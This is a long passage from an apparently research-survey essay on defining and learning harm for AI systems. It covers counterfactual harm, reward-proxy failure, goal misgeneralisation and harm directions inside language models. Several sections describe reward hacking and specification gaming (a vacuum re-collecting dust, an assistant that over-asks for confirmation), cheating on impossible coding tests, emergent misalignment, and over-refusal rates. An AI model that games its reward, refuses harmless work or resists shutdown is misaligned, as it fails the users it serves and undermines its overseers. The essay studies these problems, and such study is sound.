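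Richens and colleagues reply in an appendix that this permits too much. They describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sharpshooter then kills. The officer could not have saved him, because another sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue. But if one holds fixed that the other sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer's inaction caused the death and counts as harm. They also object that checking for harm this way requires going through every alternative action and every set of facts one could hold fixed, which quickly becomes impractical as a model grows.

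The definitions also differ on the two treatments. According to Richens and colleagues, a numerical version of the rival definition compares each patient's outcome with the best that any available action would have achieved. If survival is the default, treatment 1 harms the 16 patients in 100 who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 also harms 16 in 100, the allergic patients who would have survived on treatment 1. So this measure doesn't distinguish the treatments any better than survival rates do. Richens and colleagues accept that it may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which patients are resistant or allergic, and who should therefore choose the best treatment for each.

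In their appendix, Richens and colleagues also answer criticisms from Beckers and colleagues. One is that the Richens definition makes the default action harmless, so a doctor who follows standard practice and unintentionally kills a patient does no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison. Any action does zero harm compared with itself, but one can still compare the standard treatment with no treatment and find that it killed someone.

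Another criticism is that Richens and colleagues count only some of an action's effects in difficult cases, without explaining when to do so. They reply with two cases that have identical causal models. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, a marksman shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. People tend to think that the thief harms Bob but the marksman doesn't harm the captive. Richens and colleagues get these verdicts by ignoring the act's effect on the other wrongdoer in the first case and including it in the second. This handles both cases, but it is a large problem for anyone hoping to automate judgements of harm, because even with a correct causal model, a utility function and a baseline, someone would still have to decide which effects count.

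Richens and colleagues say that their main theorems don't carry over to the rival definition. But the difficulty behind the theorems probably affects that definition too, because both definitions depend on what would have happened under other actions, which outcome statistics don't determine.

### What behaviour reveals about a system's view of harm

If outcome data can't determine how much harm an action does, watching a system may not reveal how much harm it expects to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an observer could infer. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, chooses whatever the model predicts will give the most utility, and correctly predicts how often each outcome follows each decision in the setting where people observe it. They assume nothing about how the system works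 internally.

Suppose such a system prescribes treatment 2. Its causal model must match the observed survival rates of 50% and 80%, but many models do. By Bellot and colleagues' definition of expected harm, the system's estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. (This range comes from their definition because the formula printed with their theorem gives 0.3 to 0.5 for these treatments, which excludes the true values for both.) A system whose model implies that the drug kills no one who would have lived could therefore behave exactly like one whose model implies that it kills ten such patients in every hundred.

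That result concerns the setting where the observer has watched the system. Bellot and colleagues ask which decisions the system might make in new settings. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose results also depend on blood pressure. They construct two causal models that predict the same results in training. Then some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The first model predicts that treatment A works for 80% of these patients and treatment B for 20%. The second predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. Systems with these two models would have been indistinguishable in training but would choose different treatments for these patients.

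An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better according to every causal model that fits the observations. This is more likely if the new condition was already common in training. Experiments in several settings also help, because they narrow the range of possible models. But if the observer knows that something will change but not how, no past behaviour can rule out any decision.

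All this assumes the observer can measure the utility the system maximises. A trained system may instead pursue something that merely correlated with that utility in training. Bellot and colleagues show that if the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they can infer nothing from behaviour in training about decisions in a new setting. If the observer knows that the two usually agree in training, they can again put some limits on those decisions, though wider ones than before. Bellot and colleagues see their results as a reason to work on designing or inferring systems' causal models instead of relying on behaviour alone.

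## Why do learned reward proxies that agree in training come apart in deployment?

Reward proxies often fail because many different rewards usually fit the training data equally well, as in the four dose and money cases. This reason is simpler than the one in the theorem on factual objectives, which depends on an unlucky change in the effects of actions.

Suppose an assistant's training records contain small money transfers that the account holder confirmed and large ones that nobody confirmed. Only the large transfers did harm. The table shows three rewards that fit these records.

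| Transfer | In the training records? | Penalty for size | Penalty for no confirmation | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, confirmed | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, unconfirmed | Yes | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Large, confirmed | No | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Small, unconfirmed | No | 0 | −4 | −2 |

*Illustration only: the cases are invented.*

Let *s* be 1 for a large transfer and *u* be 1 for an unconfirmed one. Any reward of the form −(*as* + *bu*) fits the records as long as *a* + *b* = 4, because *s* and *u* are always equal in training. No number of additional records of the same two kinds would determine *a* and *b*, but one record of a large, confirmed transfer would. A feature that never appears in training, such as a new type of account, could have any weight.

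The same failure can occur in the system trained on the reward. Even if the reward is right in every training case, the system may learn a different goal that earned just as much reward. In new situations, it is still competent but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

### How rare the telling cases can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls cases where the intended goal and a proxy favour different actions "distinguishing" cases. In its example, a mouse in a maze should reach the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. When the cheese is in the corner, every route that is best by the proxy is also best by the intended goal, so training on that maze can't discourage the proxy. More precisely, a maze is distinguishing if some behaviour that is best by the proxy falls short of the best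 possible result on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount, C.

Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and β their share in deployment. Training rarely finds the best behaviour, so the analysis accepts any behaviour whose average return is within a small margin, ε, of the best. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in 99% of the training mazes and at most 1 in each of the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the margin. If β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the same mouse can lose more than 0.8 in nine out of ten deployment mazes, an average loss of more than 0.72.

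Whenever α is no larger than ε, some behaviour like this will pass. This proves that such behaviour is possible, but not that training will produce the corner-seeking mouse instead of the cheese-seeking one.

The proposed remedy, minimax-regret training, minimises the system's worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the return a system gets and the best return available in the same maze. During training, an adversary picks the mazes where the system's regret is highest. Against the corner-seeking mouse, it would choose only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and regret would exceed 0.8. If the system can see which maze it is in, any behaviour whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable loses at most 0.02 on average in deployment, whatever β is.

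The experiments used three simulated tasks. In one the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and in the third the mouse collected keys to open chests. The researchers varied the share of mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. When they drew mazes at random from this mix, the mouse learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks and about 1% in the dish task.

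The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing mazes. They stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained on those more often. All of them learned the right goal in the corner task when distinguishing mazes made up 1% of the total. The best of them, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored mazes to produce new ones. It learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share above zero, but only when the researchers supplied the exact best return for each maze.

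Nobody can supply that number outside such simulations. The realistic version of the method estimates it from the best return the system has ever achieved in that maze. In the key task, distinguishing mazes had few chests, so the mouse rarely did well in them by luck, which made it hard to tell how much better the mouse could have done. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than drawing mazes at random. If training contained no distinguishing mazes, the methods had nothing to amplify unless the edits could create some.

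A harder problem for harm is that the remedy needs a correct reward in the rare cases that distinguish the proxy from harm, so finding those cases helps only if someone can judge them correctly. When the goal is to reach cheese in a simulator, the cheese's location is known and the reward can be computed from it. A harm proxy is most likely to be wrong in exactly the distinguishing cases, and an adversary that measured regret with the same proxy wouldn't detect the error. For example, if a reward model penalised large deletions, the adversary would find no regret in an assistant's refusal to delete 80,000 duplicate files.

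### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer can't tailor a reward to an environment that nobody has seen. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes this assumption in its definition of a proxy, which must be statistically independent of the environment in which the agent acts, given the true reward. But designers do have some environment in mind, and knowing which one helps in interpreting the reward they wrote.

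*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces this idea with the example of a robot. Its engineer, Alice, expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava. Her reward does not cover lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives into the lava.

Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants. It assumes that she is likely to write a given reward to the extent that following it would produce good results, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind:

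P(written reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(k × true reward earned there by following the written one)

The number k represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward she designed. Suppose there are two candidates, one with no penalty for lava and one with a penalty of 100. No path in the training environment crosses lava, so both candidates make Alice's reward equally likely, and observing it leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A cautious planner, such as one that picks the route with the best worst-case score across the plausible rewards, therefore avoids the lava.

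The exact calculation is usually impossible, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a program can approximate it by working out how the robot would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward, then treating that behaviour as though she had demonstrated it k times. This approach rests on the claim that a written reward is good evidence about how the robot should behave in training, but no evidence about anything that training left out.

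Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with four types of terrain. In some versions the robot had a separate indicator for lava, and in others it had only raw observations and no lava detector. They report that the robot avoided lava in both cases when it combined the method with cautious planning. In another test, which resembles the transfers, two sensors always agreed in training, but in deployment one sensor read some squares as grass and the other read them as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally went to those squares because the reward happened to rely on one sensor, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

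The same caution could be harmful in a general assistant, which encounters something new in almost every conversation. If unfamiliar features might always be terrible, the safest plan is often to do nothing, which can let a patient miss a vital medicine. The method also needs a list of possible true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that these needn't be rewards a designer could have written, so the list might include "leaves the person worse off than at the baseline" even if the designer could only write rules about file sizes. But if nothing on the list is close to the harm relation, the method can't find it, however much evidence it has.

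### Combining a reward from each context

Developers who write one reward for many environments often find that fixing it in one breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then infer a common one. Each written reward counts as evidence about the same true reward, and given the true reward, the pieces of evidence are independent. So the probabilities multiply:

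P(true reward | all written rewards) ∝ P(true reward) × P(written reward 1 | true reward, environment 1) × P(written reward 2 | true reward, environment 2) × …

Suppose the developer of the three-job assistant writes one reward for money and one for files, and the only candidates for the true reward are "avoid large quantities" and "avoid leaving the person worse off", each with a prior probability of 50%. The money reward has a probability of 0.8 on either candidate, so it doesn't distinguish them. The files reward has a probability of 0.1 on the first candidate and 0.8 on the second. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the second candidate now has a probability of 89%. (The numbers are invented.)

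In one study, Ratner and colleagues gave 30 people recruited online five grid worlds and asked them to set rewards with sliders. Participants saw the path that the true reward would produce in each world and had to reproduce it, either with one reward for all five worlds or with a separate reward for each. The researchers then measured regret in 100 new worlds. In another study, people set rewards for a robot arm moving among fragile objects and a person. Across the two studies, setting separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret than setting a single shared reward.

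Ratner and colleagues found that designing a separate reward for each environment helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Otherwise, it did about as well as designing one reward for all of them. Separate design probably suits harm, since each context usually involves only some of the features relevant to harm. For example, liver function rarely matters when moving files.

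These studies can't test whether a developer's rewards all reflect one true reward, because the researchers chose a single true reward, showed everyone its results and then tested whether the method recovered it. If a developer's rewards for medicine and for money reflected different standards, the method would still return a probability distribution over common rewards, and the robot would plan with the average of that distribution.

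### Matching new cases to old ones by purpose

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to guess what the training examples were meant to teach. In one example, a person teaches a robot to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot might learn "avoid laptops", when the person meant "avoid liquids near things that water would damage".

In their method, a language model first compares the movements the person preferred with others in the same scene and summarises the difference as an intent. When the robot later meets a new object, the model determines whether it plays the same role under that intent as an object from training. For example, if someone has shown the robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, modelling clay counts as a paintbrush but a toothbrush doesn't. The original reward then scores the scene as though it contained the familiar object. The reward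 isn't retrained, so generalisation depends entirely on the matching.

Amin and colleagues report that this method beat matching by appearance or by word similarity in four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, and that it also worked on a real robot arm. A harm proxy would similarly have to match deleting the only copy of a key with sending savings to the wrong account, although the two look nothing alike. To do this, the language model would already need to be good at identifying harm. The matching is also all-or-nothing. Once the clay counts as a paintbrush, it gets the paintbrush's score, so a harm proxy built this way would give a small loss the same score as the large one it matched.

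### Rewarding means as though they were ends

In the cases so far, the training labels were correct but incomplete. A reward can also be wrong because people approve of things that usually lead to good results. They may prefer an assistant that makes backups, asks for confirmation or adds a warning because they believe these steps prevent harm. A reward model cannot learn from these choices that a backup has no value in itself.

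The keys-and-chests task shows how this can stay hidden. A mouse needs one key for each chest, and only opened chests count. Suppose picking up a key takes one move, opening a chest takes five, and the mouse has 12 moves. The faulty score gives 1 point for each chest opened and half a point for each key picked up.

| What the mouse does | Chests opened | Score with 3 keys and 10 chests | Score with 10 keys and 3 chests |
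|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 2 keys and opens 2 chests | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Takes as many keys as it can and opens 1 chest | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Takes every key and opens no chests | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |

*Illustration only: the number of moves and the points are invented.*

When keys are scarce, the mouse gets a higher faulty score by behaving correctly. When keys are plentiful, it gets a higher score by opening no chests, even though a chest is still worth twice as much as a key. The error was in the score from the start, but the mouse could exploit it only once there were more keys to collect than it could use.

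Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention two similar failures. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust dumps the dust out to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game circles to pick up points without finishing the race. An assistant rewarded for precautions might similarly ask for confirmation of every step.

More data from the same people won't correct this, because they would keep approving of backups. Showing them what happened afterwards would help, because they could then judge a backup by whether it saved anything. It would also help to include cases where a precaution is pointless, such as backing up a file that already has ten copies, and to ask whether the precaution left the person any better off.

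### Pushing an imperfect score too far

Optimising for a proxy can itself move a system away from the cases where the proxy was accurate. A reward model may rank ordinary answers very well, but training a system to maximise the reward model's score will push it towards unusual answers, some of which score highly because the reward model is wrong about them.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a mathematical version of this worry by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their model, the world has several features, all of them good, but resources are limited, so they can't all be high at once. The true utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. If a system maximises the proxy completely, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to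 raise a feature the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

Neth's example has two features, *x* and *y*, which can't be negative. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. For a harm proxy, *x* might be protection from physical injury and *y* protection from psychological harm. The table follows a system that starts with 3 of each and reduces *y* only when the resource limit requires it.

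| Stage | *x* (the proxy) | *y* (left out) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some of *y* given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true utility rises and then falls. Neth notes that in 2023 Gao and colleagues observed similar curves in a more realistic experiment that applied reinforcement learning to a simplified reward model.

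Losing everything the proxy leaves out doesn't always make things worse overall. From a start of 2 and 2, the same optimisation would raise true utility from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that the outcome would be bad under a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that nothing can increase or decrease without limit unless resources run out or true utility falls without limit.

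Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because it guarantees a bad outcome only if the features the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, and in the example *y* cannot fall below 0. Neth also considers it too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, yet a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds if something the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that thing at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximising the proxy completely must then make things worse than they were. The start at 3 and 3 meets the condition, since the best possible state with *y* at 0 is worth 4.25, but the start at 2 and 2 doesn't. Neth thinks the condition is plausible for most things we care about, because the world already has at least some balance between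 them.

I expect the condition to hold often for harm, because few people would accept losing all privacy or all peace of mind in return for fewer injuries. But the result only describes where optimisation ends. It doesn't show how much optimisation is too much, and a system that stopped at the second row of the table would have made things better.

Stopping early is one of the remedies Neth discusses. A developer could optimise the proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. The developer would only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, which is much less than measuring it. With harm, even a fall can go unnoticed. The owner of the encrypted archive hasn't noticed the lost key, so nobody would know to stop. Neth adds that the remedy assumes an AI system will let people switch it off.

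Another remedy is to use several proxies and require good results on all of them. Neth objects that they may all leave out the same thing. The proxies also need to measure different things, and having different names doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Do separate labels mean separate signals?

ArmoRM is a reward model that gives each answer 19 labelled scores, including helpfulness, safety, honesty and verbosity. Each score comes from a part of the network called a head. A small additional network sets the weight of each head based on the request, and the weighted sum of the scores is the reward. In principle, a developer could look at the safety head to see whether safety was the reason for a high reward.

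An unreviewed forum post from 2026 compared the heads on 1,600 answers. The safety head's scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with those of the honesty, truthfulness and harmlessness heads, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If four scores are this closely correlated, requiring all of them to be good is not much stricter than requiring one to be.

However, correlation doesn't prove that the heads measure the same thing, because dishonest answers may also tend to be unsafe. Comparing answers that differ in only one respect can separate these explanations. On pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity head agreed with human ratings 95% of the time, compared with 39% of preferences on ordinary pairs. But on 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety head scored the more helpful answer higher 71% of the time, and the helpfulness head did so 67% of the time. The gap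 between the two heads is small enough to be chance. Still, a head that measured only safety should have scored the more helpful answer higher about 50% of the time.

These numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. They are about one model, and the forum's automated screening rejected the post under a rule against machine-written work.

### One disposition or many local ones

Training in separate contexts might give the trained system itself separate values. According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, reward strengthens the computations that led to it in situations like the one where it was given. The system then develops a collection of "shards", each of which influences decisions only in situations like those that formed it. An assistant trained to be careful with doses and with files might acquire two separate habits of care, and a decision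 about a pension might trigger neither.

The opposing view is that training mostly shifts broad traits, so a system that becomes more careful in one context becomes more careful in general. The first evidence for this came from researchers who found that training a language model to write insecure code could also make it deceptive or inclined to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

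In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They used a language model to write difficult conversations covering 15 traits, such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible losses, in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, significantly on 30 of them, and significantly worse on three.

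The experiment that bears most directly on new contexts used only conversations about health for that 5%. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. It did significantly worse on one test, and its 3.7-point improvement on a general misalignment test could have been chance. In the reverse experiment, a model trained without any conversations about health or science still improved on health tests.

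Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the gains depended on the reward, not just on the subject matter of the conversations. When they kept the conversations from all the domains but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven. Some of the gain could have come from refusing more often, since the model trained on all domains refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But on conversations that both models answered, the model trained on all domains still did better in 19 of 20 tests. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which makes the model less helpful if the requests were harmless.

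This is good evidence against the idea that training in one context affects only that context. It is weaker evidence against shard theory, because a shard's trigger could be fairly abstract. A trigger such as "someone is about to rely on a claim I can't support" would cover both a patient asking about a drug and a programmer asking whether the tests passed. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may share such features with the training data, and consider this part of their hypothesis.

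Their own measurements across a range of OpenAI models suggest something between one general trait and many unrelated ones. The average correlation between pairs of alignment tests was only about 0.11. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation in scores, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance.

The study comes from the company that makes the models, and many of its tests are internal, so outsiders can't easily repeat it. It also measures the behaviour of the trained model, not the accuracy of a harm score. The reward came from criteria written for each conversation, so no single proxy had to work in both health and programming. What the model learned from those criteria carried over, and emergent misalignment suggests the effects of a mistake in them could spread just as widely.

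## Do language models have one representation of harm or several?

OpenAI's researchers found that training a model on health conversations can improve its behaviour in programming, but this doesn't show that the model represents harm to a patient and harm to a programmer in the same way. To find out, researchers study the model's activations, which change with every prompt, and its weights, which stay fixed after training. Almost all of this research concerns harmful requests rather than harmful outcomes.

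### Separating harm from refusal

A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may reflect only whether the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal by recording activations at two points. The first was the last token of the request (a token is a word or part of a word). The second was the last of the markers that chat software adds after the user's message to signal that the model should answer. At both points, the model has processed the whole request.

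They used three open models with seven or eight billion weights each, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and calculated two directions at every layer:

harmfulness direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests, at the end of the request

refusal direction = average for refused requests − average for accepted requests, at the last marker

The two formulas compare nearly the same groups, because models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. The exceptions help separate harmfulness from refusal. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary trading strategy. At the end of the request, activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one. At the last marker, they grouped by whether the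 model refused.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are also only slightly similar. On Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means two directions point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. By comparison, refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and accepted requests had an average of −0.14.

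### The reply-inversion experiment

Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests can make a model refuse them. On Llama 3, at the most effective layer, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. But a refusal could mean either that the model now treats the request as harmful or that the added direction merely triggered an apology.

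Zhao and colleagues therefore added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after each request. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which might also begin a refusal, while "Certainly" might begin a compliant reply. A direction that only made the model refuse should therefore keep the answer at "No", while one that made the request look harmful should change it to "Certainly".

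Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of the answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

This is causal evidence because changing the activations changed the model's answer. Probe accuracy alone can't establish causation, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

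Zhao and colleagues didn't test the two directions in quite the same way, though. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the entire input because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since these small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

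The harmfulness direction may represent something broader than harm, such as the request being bad in some way, because the experiment also worked with other questions. When the researchers asked whether a prompt encouraged wrongdoing, and whether it conflicted with ethical standards, adding the direction again pushed the answers towards "Certainly". People rated deliberate acts as more harmful than accidental ones with the same effects, and a model that learned from human writing could easily conflate harm and wrongdoing too.

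### Do categories of harm share a direction?

Zhao and colleagues next calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in a collection of harmful requests. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The refusal directions were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.89 between that category's direction and the others.

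Zero is probably the wrong baseline for judging whether a cosine of 0.6 is evidence of something shared, even though two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. Each direction runs from the average for harmless requests to the average for one harmful category. If the researchers used the same harmless requests each time, as their procedure suggests, all the directions start from the same point.

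Suppose hate speech, fraud and harmless requests were three unrelated topics whose averages were equally far apart. The averages would form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the harmless average to the other two would meet at 60°, with a cosine of 0.5. If every harmful category is equally far from the harmless requests, a cosine of 0.6 means that two harmful categories are only about 11% closer to each other than to the harmless requests. For refusal, a cosine of 0.89 means that they are less than half as far from each other as from the harmless requests.

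A more informative test is whether the direction from one category can change the model's judgement about another. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, the researchers subtracted several harmfulness directions, one at a time, and asked Qwen2 about harm again.

| Direction subtracted | Requests the model then called harmless |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
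| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

*Results at the most effective layer.*

The adult content direction worked as well as the tested category's own direction, so these two kinds of request must share a good deal. The political campaigning direction shares much less with them. The average of all the categories' directions, the closest thing here to a single harm proxy, changed only about half of the answers. But a simple average may not be the best single direction, and these figures are for one category of request on one small model.

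The harmfulness directions for different categories of harm were more similar in Llama 2 than in Llama 3 or Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models distinguish kinds of harm more finely, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and today's models are far larger.

### One direction for each domain

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (2026) supports a narrower claim than its title seems to make. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues looked for the layer where safe and unsafe prompts are easiest to separate, then fitted a linear probe there. They fitted a new direction for each domain, such as finance, law or education, and for each of 16 languages other than English, because they think that what counts as safe depends on the domain and the language. They used 500 labelled examples per domain and 200 per language.

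Their main experiments don't test a direction from finance on legal prompts, so they can't show that the domains share a representation of harm. But within a domain, a single direction can often detect harm, though some domains are much harder than others. The table gives results for their largest model, Llama 3.2 with three billion weights. F1 accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

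| Material | F1 |
|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 |
| Law | 0.98 |
| Education | 0.93 |
| Social media | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Veiled hate speech | 0.74 |

A classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.67 if half the prompts were unsafe, so 0.74 is only a modest improvement. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not fully capture subtle harms.

They also claim causal evidence for their directions, but the claim rests on a weaker test than reply inversion. A probe with weights w and constant b gives activations x the score w·x + b, and flags them if the score is above 0. The researchers took unsafe prompts that the probe had flagged, moved their activations against the probe's own direction, and scored them again with the same probe. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and ‖w‖ is the length of w, then moving the activations a distance α gives

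w·(x − αŵ) + b = (w·x + b) − α‖w‖

The score falls steadily as α increases, so every flagged prompt eventually counts as safe. This follows from the algebra, whatever the language model does with its activations. A random direction has little effect because it is nearly at right angles to w. The language model didn't generate any answers in this test, so the results don't show that it uses w.

### Layers and languages

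Different harms may also become detectable at different layers of a model. In the workshop paper *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a harm direction at every layer and measured how closely a prompt's activations aligned with it. On Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, the alignment for harmful prompts stayed near zero for about the first eight layers and then rose steadily to 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stayed around zero throughout.

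The average pattern hides differences between kinds of prompt. For prompts that disguise a harmful request, the alignment passed a set threshold at around layer 7 and rose in 83% of the steps between layers. For prompts involving social stereotypes, it didn't pass the threshold until around layer 19 and rose in only 58% of the steps, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Mohammad and Bayazıt think that a direction separating explicit harm from harmless text fits diffuse harms badly, and that detecting those harms may require several directions. The poor results on veiled hate speech are consistent with this. But stereotypes could also have been rare among the examples used to fit the direction, or labeled less consistently. If annotators rated such harms low, as the annotators in PluriHarms did, the fitted direction would detect them less well even if the model represented them well.

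How well probes detect harm also depends on the language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that probes could separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in most of 18 languages, but fell close to chance (0.5) in the later layers for two of the languages with the least training data. They fitted a new probe for each language, which rules out a failure to transfer an English direction. More likely, the models understand too little of those two languages to represent what the user wants.

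### Weights that harmful text depends on

A model could recognise each kind of harm in its own way and still use the same weights to write about all of them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such weights by estimating how much each one contributes to harmful answers. Let L be the loss on a harmful answer, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce that answer. The score of a weight W is

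I = W × ∂L/∂W

where ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to 0 changes the loss by roughly −I. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a rate of change of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The estimate treats weights one at a time and assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, so the researchers still had to remove the weights and see what happened.

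They averaged the scores over 412 harmful requests and answers. They also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions to find the weights that matter for harmless work. Then they zeroed the weights that contributed most to the harmful answers, except those that were also important for the ordinary instructions.

This removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. In Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion, answers to harmful requests became much less harmful, even in tests where the models couldn't refuse. In those tests, they often produced incoherent text instead. Performance on knowledge, mathematics and programming mostly held up, and instruction following fell the most.

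Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmfulness, but by less. The researchers also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, using trivia questions, but couldn't do so without damaging other abilities, which shows that the method can't isolate every target.

To test whether kinds of harm share these weights, Orgad and colleagues identified weights using one of five categories (malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content) and measured their effect on another. They excluded examples that belonged to both categories in a pair. When testing whether the malware weights also mattered for privacy violations, for instance, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data.

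For almost every pair of categories, removing the weights found using one substantially reduced harmfulness in the other, even for malware and hate speech, which have no obvious connection. The sets of weights for different harmful categories also overlapped considerably, but they hardly overlapped with the weights for trivia.

This is good evidence that the models rely on some of the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful text. It shows that these weights are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. When the researchers kept those weights and set the rest to 0, the model stopped working. The models might still have several separate ways of producing harmful text that all depend on a small shared set of weights.

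### Writing harmful text and recognising harm

A harm proxy has to recognise harm, an ability that Orgad and colleagues found to be largely separate from producing harmful text. They compared four abilities: writing a harmful answer, refusing a request, saying whether a request is harmful, and explaining why. Removing the weights for writing harmful answers left the other three largely intact, although the models became more likely to refuse. The sets of weights most important for each ability also differed, with any two sets sharing no more than about 3% of their weights.

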